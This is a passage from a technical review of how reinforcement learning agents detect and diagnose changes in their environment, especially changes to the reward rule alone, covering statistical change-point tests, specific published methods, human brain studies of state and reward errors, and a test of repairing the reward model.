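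A generalized likelihood-ratio test, such as the reward test in DARLING, estimates the averages from the data instead of relying on a guess. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) applies such a test to bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payouts, and its algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the options' averages. Such tests need a higher threshold, because some of the many candidate changes they compare will fit even pure noise.

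### The observation stream under the same swap

The payout swap doesn't change the distribution of the images, so the divergence is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the delay has no bound. If $p_1$ correctly describes the images after the swap, it equals $p_0$, so every $L_t$ is zero and the sum stays at zero.

In practice the designer would choose a $p_1$ that describes some other change, such as reversed controls. A simple version of the test counts how often the latent surprise exceeds a level that it passes on only 1% of normal steps, and assumes that it would pass that level on half of the steps after a change. Each high value then adds $\ln(0.5/0.01)=3.91$, and each ordinary value subtracts 0.68. If the controls reverse, the frozen model's latent surprise is high at every press, and the alarm goes off at the second press. If the payouts swap, high values still occur on 1% of steps,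 so the alarm goes off only by chance, roughly once in 5,000 steps, as before.

Running one sum for each stream roughly doubles the false alarms, since either sum can set one off. Raising both thresholds from $\ln 1000$ to $\ln 2000 = 7.60$ restores the original guarantee. In the room, the payout swap still sets off the alarm after four unpaid visits in a row, which bring the sum to 8.79.

### Why adding the errors together hides reward changes

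The advice to track a Dreamer-type agent's loss terms separately applies to any monitor, and a short calculation shows how much the separation matters. Suppose a model predicts the reward and 100 features of the next observation, and the monitor divides each error by its usual standard deviation. If the scaled errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of their 101 squares has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{202}\approx14.2$.

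If the reward rule changes and the reward error shifts by three standard deviations, the total rises by 9 on average. That is about 0.6 of the total's standard deviation, too small to detect on a single step. The squared reward error alone has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2=1.41$, so the same increase is 6.4 standard deviations. Averaging over many steps makes the change easier to detect in the total, but the total needs about a hundred times as many steps as the reward channel to show it equally clearly.

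A likelihood ratio combines the channels differently. If the observation and the reward are independent given the situation and action, the joint ratio splits into a sum of two terms:

$$L_t=\ln\frac{p_1(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}+\ln\frac{p_1(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

If only the rewards change, a correct $p_1$ makes the same predictions about observations as $p_0$, so the first term is exactly zero on every step. The 100 features therefore add no noise, and the joint test detects the change as fast as a test on rewards alone.

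This works only if $p_1$ is accurate. Suppose the monitor has to estimate the new average of all 101 errors from $n$ steps after the change. Each estimate is a little off, and those mistakes count against the new model. The expected gain per further step is

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(9-\frac{101}{n}\Bigr),$$

which is negative until $n$ reaches 12. If the monitor estimates only the reward average and keeps the old observation model, the 101 becomes 1, and the gain is positive after a single step.

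So a likelihood ratio with a learned alternative avoids the dilution if the agent has met the new rule before and trained a good model on it, or if the monitor includes an alternative in which only the reward model differs. The dilution returns when the rule is new and the alternative covers the whole model.

### Detectors that keep a library of models

*Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, an early approach that keeps several models of the environment, each with its own estimates of transitions and rewards, and uses whichever has predicted best recently. If all of them predict badly, it starts a new one. Each model's score is a weighted average of the quality of its reward predictions, with fixed weight $\Omega$, and of its transition predictions, with weight $1-\Omega$.

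The weight $\Omega$ makes the trade-off between the two errors explicit, but no value suits every change. If the errors have equal, independent noise, a shift of three standard deviations in the reward error moves the mixed score by 2.1 of its own standard deviations when $\Omega=0.5$, but by only 0.3 when $\Omega=0.1$. An equally large shift in the transition error moves the score by 3.0 standard deviations when $\Omega=0.1$. With a separate score for each error, either shift would appear as three standard deviations.

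*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) describes RL-CD's rule for spotting new contexts as heuristic and hard to interpret, and notes that storing transition and reward estimates for every context takes a lot of memory. The paper's own method runs a change detector on the sequence of states and rewards together. It needs no model of the environment, but it assumes that the pattern of changes is known.

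Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*, replaced RL-CD's score with CUSUM-type sequential tests. The agent follows the best policy for its current model while the tests run. The new method has fewer parameters, and they are easier to interpret because a threshold in nats corresponds to a false alarm rate. The abstract reports better results than the methods of the time on several problems, but does not specify whether only the rewards changed in any of them.

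Detection can be slow if the agent keeps following its old policy. Suppose the left platform's payout probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the right one's rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Each visit to the left platform provides 0.51 nats of evidence, so an alarm takes about 14 visits. Each visit to the right provides 1.76 nats, so an alarm takes only about four. Padakandla and colleagues describe a method by Banerjee, Liu and How that uses two thresholds to exploit this difference. It gives up a little reward to detect changes faster, but it requires a complete model of every context in advance.

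### MBCD and its single joint model

Alegre and colleagues' method, MBCD, extends the approach to continuous states and actions. For each context, it trains five neural networks that together predict the next state and the reward as one normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every component. It keeps a running sum for each known context to compare that context's model with the current one, and another sum to detect a context the agent has never seen.

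For known contexts, the sums are proper likelihood ratios with learned alternatives, so they would detect a familiar reward rule without dilution if its model is accurate. Alegre and colleagues cite a proof that, for a shift specified in advance, the delay of such a test does not depend on how many numbers the model predicts.

The test for new contexts has no learned alternative. In its place it uses a normal distribution whose mean lies $\delta$ standard deviations from whatever has just arrived, in every component. The probability this assigns to the data is therefore always the same. With $d$ components and scaled errors $z_i$, the log-likelihood ratio works out to

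$$L_t=\tfrac12\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d}z_i^2-d\,\delta^2\Bigr).$$

This is again a sum of squares over all channels, so a change in one channel is diluted by the others. The main test uses a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, with 17 state components, one reward component and $\delta = 2$. In normal running the squares add up to about 18, and $L_t$ averages $\tfrac12(18-72)=-27$. A reward-only change makes the average positive only if the reward error exceeds $\sqrt{54}\approx7.3$ standard deviations. With the same test on the reward alone, the threshold would be only 1.7 standard deviations.

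Alegre and colleagues tested reward-only changes. The runner's reward depends on how close its speed is to a target that is not part of its state, and one kind of change sets a new target between 1.5 and 2.5. The other changes were a head wind and a joint that stopped working or reversed its torque. A plot shows the running sums crossing the threshold only a few steps after a change. The method started a separate model for the new target speed, but it put the wind in the same context as normal running because the wind altered the dynamics too little to matter.

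The success with the target speed fits the formula only if the reward is almost deterministic and the model predicts it precisely. When the runner moves at the old target of 1.5 and the new one is 2, the reward drops by 0.5. If the model's reward errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.05, this drop is ten standard deviations. The sum then grows by $\tfrac12(18+100-72)=23$ per step and passes the threshold of 100 on the fifth step. With noisier rewards, the same new target would leave the sum at zero.

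A threshold of 100 corresponds to a false alarm rate of about $10^{-43}$, far lower than necessary. In the two-platform room, a likelihood-ratio test would take about 57 visits to detect the swap with that threshold, compared with about five with a threshold of $\ln 1000$. Alegre and colleagues found that delays stayed short even with such conservative settings, but the changes they tested produced very large errors.

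In a second environment, a particle had to reach a hidden goal in a maze where either the walls or the goal moved. Moving the goal changed only the reward. The model predicts two coordinates and a reward, so dilution is much weaker, and a reward error of four standard deviations is enough to make the sum for a new context start growing ($\delta$ is 2.5). MBCD's reward stayed high through these changes, while a single-model agent and a model-free agent sometimes failed. In another experiment with the runner, the context changed every 25 steps, and MBCD performed almost as well as an agent that had the best policy for every context and knew about each change immediately.

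These results measure how much reward the agent earned. The paper has no table of delays or false alarms by kind of change, and a single joint alarm can't show which prediction failed. MBCD's normal distribution treats the components as independent, so $L_t$ is a sum with one term per component. To separate reward errors from the rest, a monitor can keep a running sum of the reward term alone, which takes almost no extra computation.

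### Comparing windows of experience

*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025) uses no prediction errors. Its method, SWOKS, compares recent experience with older experience and checks whether the difference has grown. The paper, too, starts from the point that observations alone can't reveal a change that affects only rewards.

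In SWOKS, each data point consists of the reward, the action and the policy network's internal encoding of the observation. Every 240 steps, SWOKS measures the sliced Wasserstein distance between the latest 240 points and 240 old ones. This distance estimates how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. SWOKS then compares the latest 125 distances with the previous 125 in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To limit false alarms, it multiplies the older distances by 1.1 and requires a significance level of 0.001.

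To counter dilution, SWOKS multiplies the reward by the square root of the encoding's length before measuring distances. In the example with 100 scaled errors, multiplying the reward error by 10 means that a reward shift of three standard deviations moves the total by 6.3 of the total's standard deviations, nearly as much as in the reward channel alone. However, the weighting makes changes in observations harder to detect. If all 100 observation errors shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the unweighted total moves by 0.6 of its standard deviation, but the weighted total moves by only 0.06 because reward noise dominates it. When rewards are deterministic, as in the main benchmark, there is no reward noise, so the weighting is harmless.

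That benchmark, the CT-graph, is a small tree in which the agent makes two binary choices to reach one of four leaves. The high reward is 1 and the penalty for failure is 0.1. The four tasks have the same observations and transitions but different reward functions, so every change in this experiment was reward-only. The tasks came in the order 1-2-3-4 and then repeated. In five runs, SWOKS appeared to learn all four, while a comparison method without task detection couldn't maintain its performance on all of them. When Dick and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 1.4, the test misidentified tasks 2, 3 and 4 as task 1 and so missed the reward-only changes.

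Dick and colleagues also ran SWOKS on the Half-Cheetah contexts of Alegre and colleagues, where it earned more reward than MBCD, which had grouped similar tasks together. MBCD ran without its simulated experience so that all methods had the same data. The fourth change, which raises the target speed from the default 1.5 to 2, affects only the reward by Alegre and colleagues' definition, though Dick and colleagues describe all the changes as changes in the physics.

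SWOKS is slow to detect changes by design. With 125 distances in each group, the test requires a gap of about 0.25 between the two distributions. Even if every distance after a change is larger than every earlier one, the test needs about 31 new distances, which take some 7,400 steps to collect. The method also switches detection off for 50,000 steps after each new task, because a policy that is still learning changes its own data. The runner's task changed every 40,000 steps, so if that pause applied there too, detection was off at the first change.

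SWOKS repeats its test for as long as the agent runs, and Dick and colleagues chose the multiplier from preliminary trials, so the significance level of 0.001 isn't a false alarm rate. They leave the multiplier's exact relation to the error rates to future work.

### Setting thresholds from recorded episodes

The CUSUM guarantee can also fail in practice because it assumes that each step's evidence is independent, while a real reward model tends to be wrong for several steps in a row. Suppose the left platform draws its payout once and then repeats it for four visits. It still pays on nine visits in ten on average, but one four-visit block in ten is now entirely unpaid, which is enough to raise the alarm at $\ln 1000$. The average time between false alarms falls from 9,220 visits to 40.

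*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) addresses this problem for episodic tasks. The setup is a trained agent with a fixed policy and a record of its rewards from many normal episodes. Rewards within an episode depend on each other, and their noise varies with the time step, but the episodes are independent. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat each episode's rewards as a single vector $X$ and estimate its mean and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the record.

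Their basic test assumes that every step's reward falls by the same amount. For normally distributed rewards, the best statistic is then the weighted sum $\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$, which gives noisy steps little weight. If an episode has two steps with independent noise of standard deviation 1 and 10, the weights are 1 and 0.01, and the ordinary sum of rewards would need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the same fall. A second version allows for falls that affect only part of the episode, and a third runs the second alongside two standard tests.

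Thresholds come from a resampling procedure. It draws whole episodes at random from the record, which preserves the dependence between steps within each episode, and joins them into an artificial run in which nothing changes. It then applies the test throughout the run and saves the most extreme result. After many such runs, it sets the threshold so that only 5% of them would have raised an alarm.

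Greenberg and Mannor tested this in simulations of a pendulum, the Half-Cheetah runner, and a humanoid, recording between 3,000 and 10,000 normal episodes for each. The false alarm rate was close to the intended 5% per 30 to 50 episodes. The changes to the environment included different gravity, mass and limb length, which alter the dynamics, and a higher control cost, the penalty for using force. Since the policy was fixed, this last change affected only the reward.

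The new tests detected the higher control costs in every run, usually within a few episodes. The simple average, CUSUM and a standard multivariate test had very poor detection rates. On the pendulum, the simple average missed the change even when the control cost had tripled. A standard CUSUM fails here because it treats data points as independent and because large swings in other parts of the reward hide a small extra cost.

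Smaller changes took more history to detect. On the runner, comparing the last five episodes was enough to detect a 30% increase in control cost, but a 10% increase showed only over 50 episodes. The weighted test failed with a longer pendulum because some rewards fell while those with the highest weights rose slightly, so the weighted sum wrongly indicated an improvement. The mixed version, which combines the partial-drop test with the two standard tests, worked in every scenario.

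These tests use the raw reward, so they raise the same alarm for stronger gravity as for a higher control cost. They compare each reward with the average for its time step, which is equivalent to using a reward model whose only input is the time step. Running the tests on the reward residual instead would largely avoid confusing the two changes. Greenberg and Mannor note that their tests apply to any episodic signal, but nobody seems to have published a version that uses the reward residual.

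The resampling procedure also suits a monitor with two streams because it sets a common threshold for several test statistics to limit their joint false alarms. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how much the two streams overlap. The procedure needs the reward residual and the observation error from the same episodes, recorded under the policy the agent will use. For the runner, 300 recorded episodes gave reasonable results.

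## What to conclude when one signal fires and the other does not

When a monitor has one alarm for the reward error and one for the observation error, either alarm, both, or neither can be on, and each combination has several possible causes. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a prediction error shows only that something departed from expectation, not what caused it or whether it matters. Finding the cause takes a further check. Some checks take much less effort than others, and the easiest needs no new data because it reuses a reward the agent has already received.

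### Scoring each reward twice

At each step, the agent predicts a state $\hat s_t$ before the new picture arrives and then estimates the state $s_t$ from the picture. The reward model can use either state, which gives two scores for the same reward. The observed-state score, $r_t-\hat r(s_t)$, is the ordinary reward residual, and the predicted-state score is $r_t-\hat r(\hat s_t)$. If the agent predicts several possible states, $\hat r(\hat s_t)$ is the average predicted reward over them. In a Dreamer-type agent, $s_t$ is the posterior and $\hat s_t$ is the prior, so the predicted-state score takes one more pass through the reward head.

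The two scores differ by an amount that we can call the arrival gap, and the received reward splits exactly into three parts:

$$r_t=\underbrace{r_t-\hat r(s_t)}_{\text{observed-state score}}+\underbrace{\hat r(s_t)-\hat r(\hat s_t)}_{\text{arrival gap}}+\underbrace{\hat r(\hat s_t)}_{\text{expected reward}}.$$

The observed-state score changes when the reward in a place differs from what the model learned. The arrival gap changes when the agent ends up in a place with a different reward from the one it was heading for. The expected reward changes when the agent chooses different actions. The table gives the averages for an agent with frozen models in the two-platform room.

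| What happened | Average reward | Observed-state score | Arrival gap | Predicted-state score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A: payouts swap | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| B: controls reverse | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| A fault makes the policy press "go right" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and B together | 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
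| C: walls repainted, and the model mistakes the left platform for the right one | 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Three unrelated faults cut the average reward from 0.9 to 0.1, and each one shows up in a different column. Swapping the rewards raises both scores, while reversing the controls raises only the predicted-state score. When both changes happen together, the agent lands on the right platform, which now gives the reward the left one used to give. The agent's reward doesn't change, so a monitor that tracks only reward would miss both changes.

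The arrival gap doesn't include the received reward, so an agent can compute it even where a monitor hides the rewards, and random payouts add no noise to it. Suppose the robot has always slipped to the right platform on 20% of "go left" presses, and the model has learned this, so it expects a reward of 0.74 per step. If the slips rise to 50%, both the predicted-state score and the arrival gap average −0.24. Detecting this change at three standard errors takes about 30 steps with the predicted-state score and 16 with the arrival gap.

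All this follows from the structure of the model, not from an experiment. Domberg and Schildbach, who predicted rewards along imagined paths, measured only the predicted-state score. In one test, they tripled the gear ratio of a simulated robot arm's elbow while the arm held a ball at a target. The observation error more than doubled, from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the reward error rose sharply. The reward rule had not changed, so the rise in reward error probably came from the arrival gap, but only the observed-state score could confirm that.

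### Where the two scores mislead

The predicted-state score can't reveal a change in dynamics between places that give the same reward. In the blocking maze, both scores stay at zero when the agent walks into the new wall, and only the observation error shows the change.

A reward head may also ignore the picture. In a Dreamer-type agent, the head receives the recurrent state, which carries information about the last action. During training, "go left" always came with the left platform, so the head may have learned to predict 0.9 from the action alone. After the controls reverse, it would still predict 0.9 even though the picture shows the right platform. Both scores would then average −0.8, and change B would look the same as change A. The designer can check for this before deployment by giving the head a recorded "go left" with a picture of the right platform. If the prediction doesn't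 drop to about 0.1, the monitor needs a separate reward model that takes only the current picture as input.

Hidden causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the left platform pays from a hopper behind the wall, and the hopper starts refilling more slowly. This is a change in dynamics, because the number of coins in the hopper is part of the state. But no picture shows the hopper, so the observed-state score falls just as it would if the payout rule had changed. The agent can't tell the two changes apart until it finds an observation that depends on the hopper.

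The scores also depend on an accurate state estimate. As the last row of the table shows, a misread picture gives the same numbers as A and B together. To tell them apart, the monitor can encode and decode the picture without using the agent's history. It reconstructs the right platform well under reversed controls, because that picture is familiar, but reconstructs a repainted wall badly.

### Reward error alone

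When the observed-state score is high but the observations are as predictable as before, the reward rule may have changed. The other possible explanations are chance, a hidden cause and a faulty reward sensor.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out because the agent only has to continue as before. Each unpaid visit to the left platform is nine times as likely after a swap as before it. If the initial probability that the payouts have just swapped is one in a thousand, it rises to 42% after three unpaid visits in a row, 87% after four and 98% after five. In a room where the payouts swap so often that the initial probability is one in ten, two unpaid visits raise it to 90%. People adjust in a similar way. *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning* reports that participants changed their behaviour reliably after an error when changes were common and noise was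 low. When changes were rare and noise was high, small errors were ambiguous, and participants also took their recent errors into account.

A dead sensor that always reports 0 is hard to distinguish from a payout swap on the left platform, because both leave most visits unpaid. A single payout would rule out a dead sensor. After a swap, the agent would wait ten visits on average for one on the left platform, but only 1.1 on the right. Going right once is therefore the agent's most informative action, and it loses only 0.72 in discounted reward if nothing has changed. If the right platform doesn't pay either, somebody should test the sensor directly with a reward of known size.

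Some sensor faults are obvious immediately, such as one that halves every reward and so reports 0.5, a number that never occurs in this room. A sensor fault tends to distort all rewards in the same way, while a new payout rule can raise some and lower others. To the agent, a broken sensor and a new reward function are the same thing, since the reward is whatever number arrives. The difference matters to the people who run the agent, because if they retrain the reward model on a broken sensor's readings, the agent will learn to pursue those readings instead of the intended reward.

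The easiest way to check for a hidden cause is to search old records. If a hidden switch occasionally turns the left platform off, the normal episodes should contain earlier stretches of unrewarded visits, provided they cover a long enough period. If they contain none, the monitor can keep the old reward model and continue computing its residual. If the residual returns to zero without any repair, that suggests a switch.

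### Observation error alone

An alarm on the observations can indicate a harmful change even when the observed-state score is normal. The reversed controls produce this pattern, and the agent loses 0.8 per step. The designer should therefore check the arrival gap first. In the room, this gap averages −0.8 after the reversal and stays at zero after a repainting that the model recognizes.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the change is harmless, because the loss may come later. The value function looks further ahead, but it is still based on the old dynamics. After the reversal it gives the right platform a value of 8.2 and the left a value of 9, a loss of only 0.8. But an agent that keeps pressing "go left" stays on the right platform for good, which is worth 1, so the real loss is 8.

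If the arrival gap is zero, the remaining explanations are a cosmetic change, irrelevant noise, and a change in dynamics that hasn't affected the rewards yet. The agent can separate the first two by repeating the same action. Repainted walls produce the same error both times, pixel for pixel, while a flickering screen in the corner produces a different error each time. A change in dynamics produces errors at particular places and after particular actions, as with the blocked square in the maze, and the agent has usually seen the resulting picture before.

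It also helps to check which parts of the observation were predicted badly. In 2025, Domberg and Schildbach found that most of the changes they made raised the average error over the whole observation, but some left it indistinguishable from noise, even though individual variables often showed a clear error. Changes such as stronger gravity often caused small errors in many variables, while a local defect caused large errors in a few. When they altered the arm's elbow, the worst prediction was for the elbow's own rotational velocity, while the position of the arm's root and the velocity of its wrist showed little or no change. They suggest monitoring single variables or groups of them in such cases.

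The quadcopter experiment gave a real example of change B. When the researchers moved the trained agent from simulation to a real drone, the prediction errors quickly revealed flipped coordinate frames and mismatched control outputs, which they then fixed. A mismatch in vertical velocity persisted, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

### Both errors high

If a monitor uses only the predicted-state score and both alarms fire at once, the most likely cause is a change in dynamics. Computing the observed-state score is enough to check this. If that score is normal, the reward function is probably unchanged and the agent is reaching states it didn't predict.

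If the observed-state score is high as well, either the reward function has changed too or the reward model is making mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The walker that fell to its knees when gravity rose by 50% is an example of the second case, since a trained walker has little experience of kneeling. To tell which it is, the designer can check the residuals from only the steps where the agent was in a familiar situation, such as when the walker is upright. If those residuals are normal, the reward model needs more experience and the reward function is probably unchanged.

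When no familiar steps are left, several reward models trained separately on the same records can help show whether the payout rule has changed or the situation is unfamiliar. The models tend to agree in situations that the records cover and to disagree elsewhere. After a payout swap on a familiar platform, they all still predict 0.9 and are all wrong. Wide disagreement suggests instead that the records don't cover the situation, in which case the residual is weak evidence about the payout rule.

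### Falling returns without either error

An agent can lose reward while all its predictions are correct. If the observed-state score and the arrival gap both average zero, only the expected reward remains in the decomposition, so the agent must be choosing actions or visiting places for which it predicts less reward. The most likely reason is a fault in the policy, such as a bad training update or a corrupted file. The designer can test for this without new experience by feeding recorded observations to the policy and comparing its actions with the recorded ones. In the room, a healthy policy presses "go left" in response to the old pictures, whereas a faulty one may choose a different action.

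If the actions match, the agent may be starting from worse places. Starting each episode farther from the goal of a maze lowers the reward per step without making the model's predictions wrong, unless the model also predicts the starting position. The change may also be too small to cross the alarm threshold, or a model that keeps learning may have adapted to it before the monitor raised an alarm.

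A change in a place the agent never visits can't explain a fall in its returns, because those returns stay the same. The change may make higher returns possible, but only a comparison with an agent that explores would reveal that this agent is missing them.

### HYDRA's three monitors

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, an agent design that monitors several kinds of failure separately, and tests it in three simulated domains. HYDRA plans its actions with a hand-written model of the environment. One monitor checks for objects of an unknown type. Another measures plan inconsistency, the difference between the states that followed from a plan and the states the model simulated for it. The third measures reward divergence, the absolute difference between the received reward and the reward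 predicted by a neural network trained in the unchanged environment.

HYDRA used unknown-object detection, plan inconsistency and reward divergence together only in Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds in which the player launches birds at pigs hidden in block structures. In this game, plan inconsistency is 50 points for each pig whose fate differs from the simulation, plus the difference between the greatest heights the bird reached in the simulation and in the game. Its alarm threshold is 10. HYDRA reports a change if it detects an unknown object, or if plan inconsistency or reward divergence exceeds its threshold for more than three episodes in a row. When it detects an unknown object, it shoots one bird at it to find out what the object does.

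If the game halved the score for each pig, the birds would still fly and the pigs would still die as simulated. Plan inconsistency would not change but reward divergence would rise, so the two monitors together could identify a reward-only change. Mohan and colleagues did not test this. Their list of eight kinds of change includes a change of goal, but none of their three domains supported one.

One test measured how well reward divergence alone separates changed levels from normal ones. The reward-prediction network had learned from about 15,000 shots, and its typical error on normal levels was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUC was 0.909 when gravity stopped acting on the birds, 0.865 when a butterfly gave nearby pigs extra health, 0.855 when a magician turned objects into pigs, and 0.764 when a radioactive area killed any bird. The other five changes scored between 0.528 and 0.546,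 barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. They included a storm that pushes the birds, so an ordinary reward error is weak evidence that the physics hasn't changed.

The high scores come from changes in how the game works, because the network predicts reward using only the scene before the shot and the chosen action. It doesn't use the outcome that actually followed, so its error resembles the predicted-state score and mixes changed payouts with changed dynamics. A second network that predicts reward from the scene after the shot would supply the missing score. The paper reports no comparable accuracy for plan inconsistency on the same levels, so we can't tell how often the monitors disagreed.

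The object monitor recognized all 13 known types of object in normal levels, but it misclassified a new orange bird as an ordinary red one. Reward divergence barely responded to the orange bird either, with an AUC of 0.536. The agent could still play the game, so missing this change did little harm.

Once HYDRA has found a change, it looks for the cause by trying small alterations to its planning model, such as adding 0.2 to one quantity. It simulates the old plan with each altered model and prefers small alterations that bring plan inconsistency below the threshold. Each alteration is a hypothesis about what changed, so the search works as a diagnosis. But plan inconsistency compares only states, so the search could never identify a new scoring rule.

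### Models with a separate factor for each kind of change

The same kind of search can include rewards if the learned model has a small, separate set of adjustable parameters for the observation function ($\theta_o$), the dynamics ($\theta_s$) and the reward function ($\theta_r$). The rest of the model is shared and frozen. After an alarm, the designer fits each set alone to the recent data and compares how much each fit improves the log-likelihood.

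Suppose the agent visits the left platform ten times after the payout swap and receives one payout. Changing $\theta_r$ so that the platform pays with probability 0.1 improves the fit by 17.6 nats, while changing $\theta_s$ or $\theta_o$ does not improve it. Now suppose the controls have reversed instead, and the old model assigned probability 0.01 to reaching the right platform after "go left". Changing $\theta_s$ to raise that probability to 0.99 improves the fit by 4.6 nats per press, or 46 nats after ten presses. Changing $\theta_r$ gives essentially no improvement, because the right platform's payout probability has not changed.

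Some causes can't be distinguished by any experiment inside the room, even with unlimited data. For example, reversed controls produce the same results as buttons that work as before but lead to platforms that have swapped both their appearance and their payouts. In either case, "go left" produces a picture of the old right platform and a payout one time in ten, and "go right" produces a picture of the old left platform and a payout nine times in ten.

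The usual tie-breaker is to prefer the explanation with fewer changes, which here is $\theta_s$ alone rather than $\theta_o$ and $\theta_r$ together. Mohan and colleagues justify a similar preference with an argument from fault diagnosis: if parts fail independently, two simultaneous failures are far rarer than one. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of failing, both fail together one time in a million. The argument is weaker for software, where a single update can change the controls and the scoring at once. Both explanations lead to the same action, "go right", so the tie doesn't affect action choice, but it does affect repair because the explanations differ on whether the reward model is out of date.

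### State and reward errors in the human brain

Neuroscientists have looked for the same two errors in people. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) scanned 20 students with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. They excluded from the analysis two students whose earnings could plausibly have come from random choices. In each trial, participants saw an abstract picture and pressed left or right. The press led to one of two further pictures, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A second press led to one of three final pictures, worth 0, 10 or 25 cents.

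The first session had 80 trials without any rewards, and the researchers told participants what to press each time. Participants could learn which pictures followed which presses, but nothing about payouts. During a break they learned what each final picture was worth, and in a second session of 80 trials they chose freely for money. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 participants picked the better option, which would happen by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. This is modest evidence that they had learned the transitions without rewards and could use them.

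The state prediction error was 1 minus the probability of the picture that appeared, according to the participant's fitted model. A transition with a learned probability of 0.7 gives an error of 0.3, and the alternative transition gives an error of 0.7. Activity rose with this error in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, and in the lateral prefrontal cortex. In some of these areas, it did so even in the unrewarded session. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, correlated with the reward prediction error but not with the state prediction error.

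The "reward prediction error" in this experiment is a temporal-difference (TD) error. Each final picture always paid the same amount, and participants knew the amounts, so the reward residual given the observed picture was always zero. The final picture they reached did vary, which makes the striatal signal closer to the predicted-state score.

*Changes in neural patterns following error-induced learning* (Möhring, 2024) describes a larger experiment, published by Möhring and Gläscher in 2023, that comes close to testing changes A and B on people. Each of 44 participants pressed a button that led to a blue or a red pair of boxes, then opened one box of the pair, which held 0, 4 or 6 euros. In each of five runs, the researchers once reversed the buttons, so that the press for blue now led to red, and once swapped the contents of the boxes within each pair. They gave both colours similar rewards,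 so that a reversed button caused a large state error but almost no reward error. Across the experiment, the correlation between the two errors was 0.06, compared with −0.37 in the second session of the 2010 study.

The state error again correlated with activity in the intraparietal sulcus, and also in the nearby precuneus, while the reward error again correlated with activity in the ventral striatum. In this design, the reward error when a box is opened is the difference between the reward and the value of that box in the colour actually reached, so it equals the reward residual given the observed state. Activity in the ventral striatum therefore correlated with the reward error under either definition. Gläscher took part in both studies, so this replication isn't independent, but Möhring cites other studies that found the same areas with related tasks.

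Möhring and Gläscher also found that the pattern of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, changed more from one trial to the next at the choice of box after a box swap, while the pattern in the precuneus changed more at the choice of button after a button reversal. But the separation isn't complete, because part of the orbitofrontal cortex also responded to state errors. Attention could also explain the activity, because any surprise attracts it. Gläscher and colleagues found that the state error explained activity in the intraparietal sulcus better than the size of the reward error did, but they couldn't rule attention out. Both studies are correlational, so neither shows that these regions compute the errors or that people need these regions to notice a change.

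For artificial agents, the studies show that one learner can track both errors at once and that a well-designed task can make them vary independently. They don't show that an agent needs two separate modules, or how large an error should be before it triggers an alarm. A designer can also log both of an artificial agent's errors directly instead of inferring them from indirect measurements.

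## Repairing the reward model after a reward-only change

When the checks point to a reward-only change, most of what the agent has learned is still right. After the payout swap in the two-platform room, "go left" still leads left and each platform looks the same, and only the two stored rewards are wrong. The agent can keep its dynamics model, relearn the rewards, and work out new values and actions by planning with the corrected model. Planning takes computation but no new experience. In agents built on neural networks, both relearning and planning can go wrong, and a 2020 test shows how.

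### A test with one changed reward

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, modelled on experiments that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit in people and rodents. Its environment, which Wan and colleagues later adopted, has two end points on opposite sides. Reaching one gives a reward of 4, reaching the other gives 2, and every other step gives 0. Once the agent has learned this, the researchers cut the reward of 4 to 1.

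The task is hard because, after the cut, every training episode starts inside a zone around the first end point that the agent can enter but not leave. The agent repeatedly collects the new reward of 1 and sees nothing outside the zone. The researchers periodically pause its learning and test it from starting points outside the zone. To do well, it must head for the second end point from places it hasn't visited since the change.

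Cutting the first end point's reward from 4 to 1 reverses the best direction on nearly every square outside the zone. With a discount factor of 0.97, as in the grid world of the 2020 study, an agent 13 steps from both end points values going to the first at $4 \times 0.97^{12} = 2.78$ before the cut and going to the second at $2 \times 0.97^{12} = 1.39$. After the cut, the first is worth only 0.69. Both before and after the cut, one end point has twice the reward of the other, and it is the better goal unless it is at least 23 steps farther away. Few squares meet that condition because the grid is only 25 squares long.

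Only one number in the reward model needs correcting. Because the rewards are deterministic, the first arrival after the cut gives a residual of $1 - 4 = -3$, which is all the information the agent needs. However, the episodes start in different places, so a method that compares recent observations with older ones, such as SWOKS, could detect a change. LoCA is therefore a much better test of repairing the reward model than of detecting that the reward has changed.

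The original score, the LoCA regret, is the number of training steps after the agent can start anywhere again, with each step weighted by the share of test runs that still miss the better end point. An ideal planner scores 0 because it has already worked out the new policy. In 2022 Wan and colleagues replaced this score with a yes-or-no test, in which an agent is adaptive if its average return comes close to the best possible both before the cut and while it trains inside the zone.

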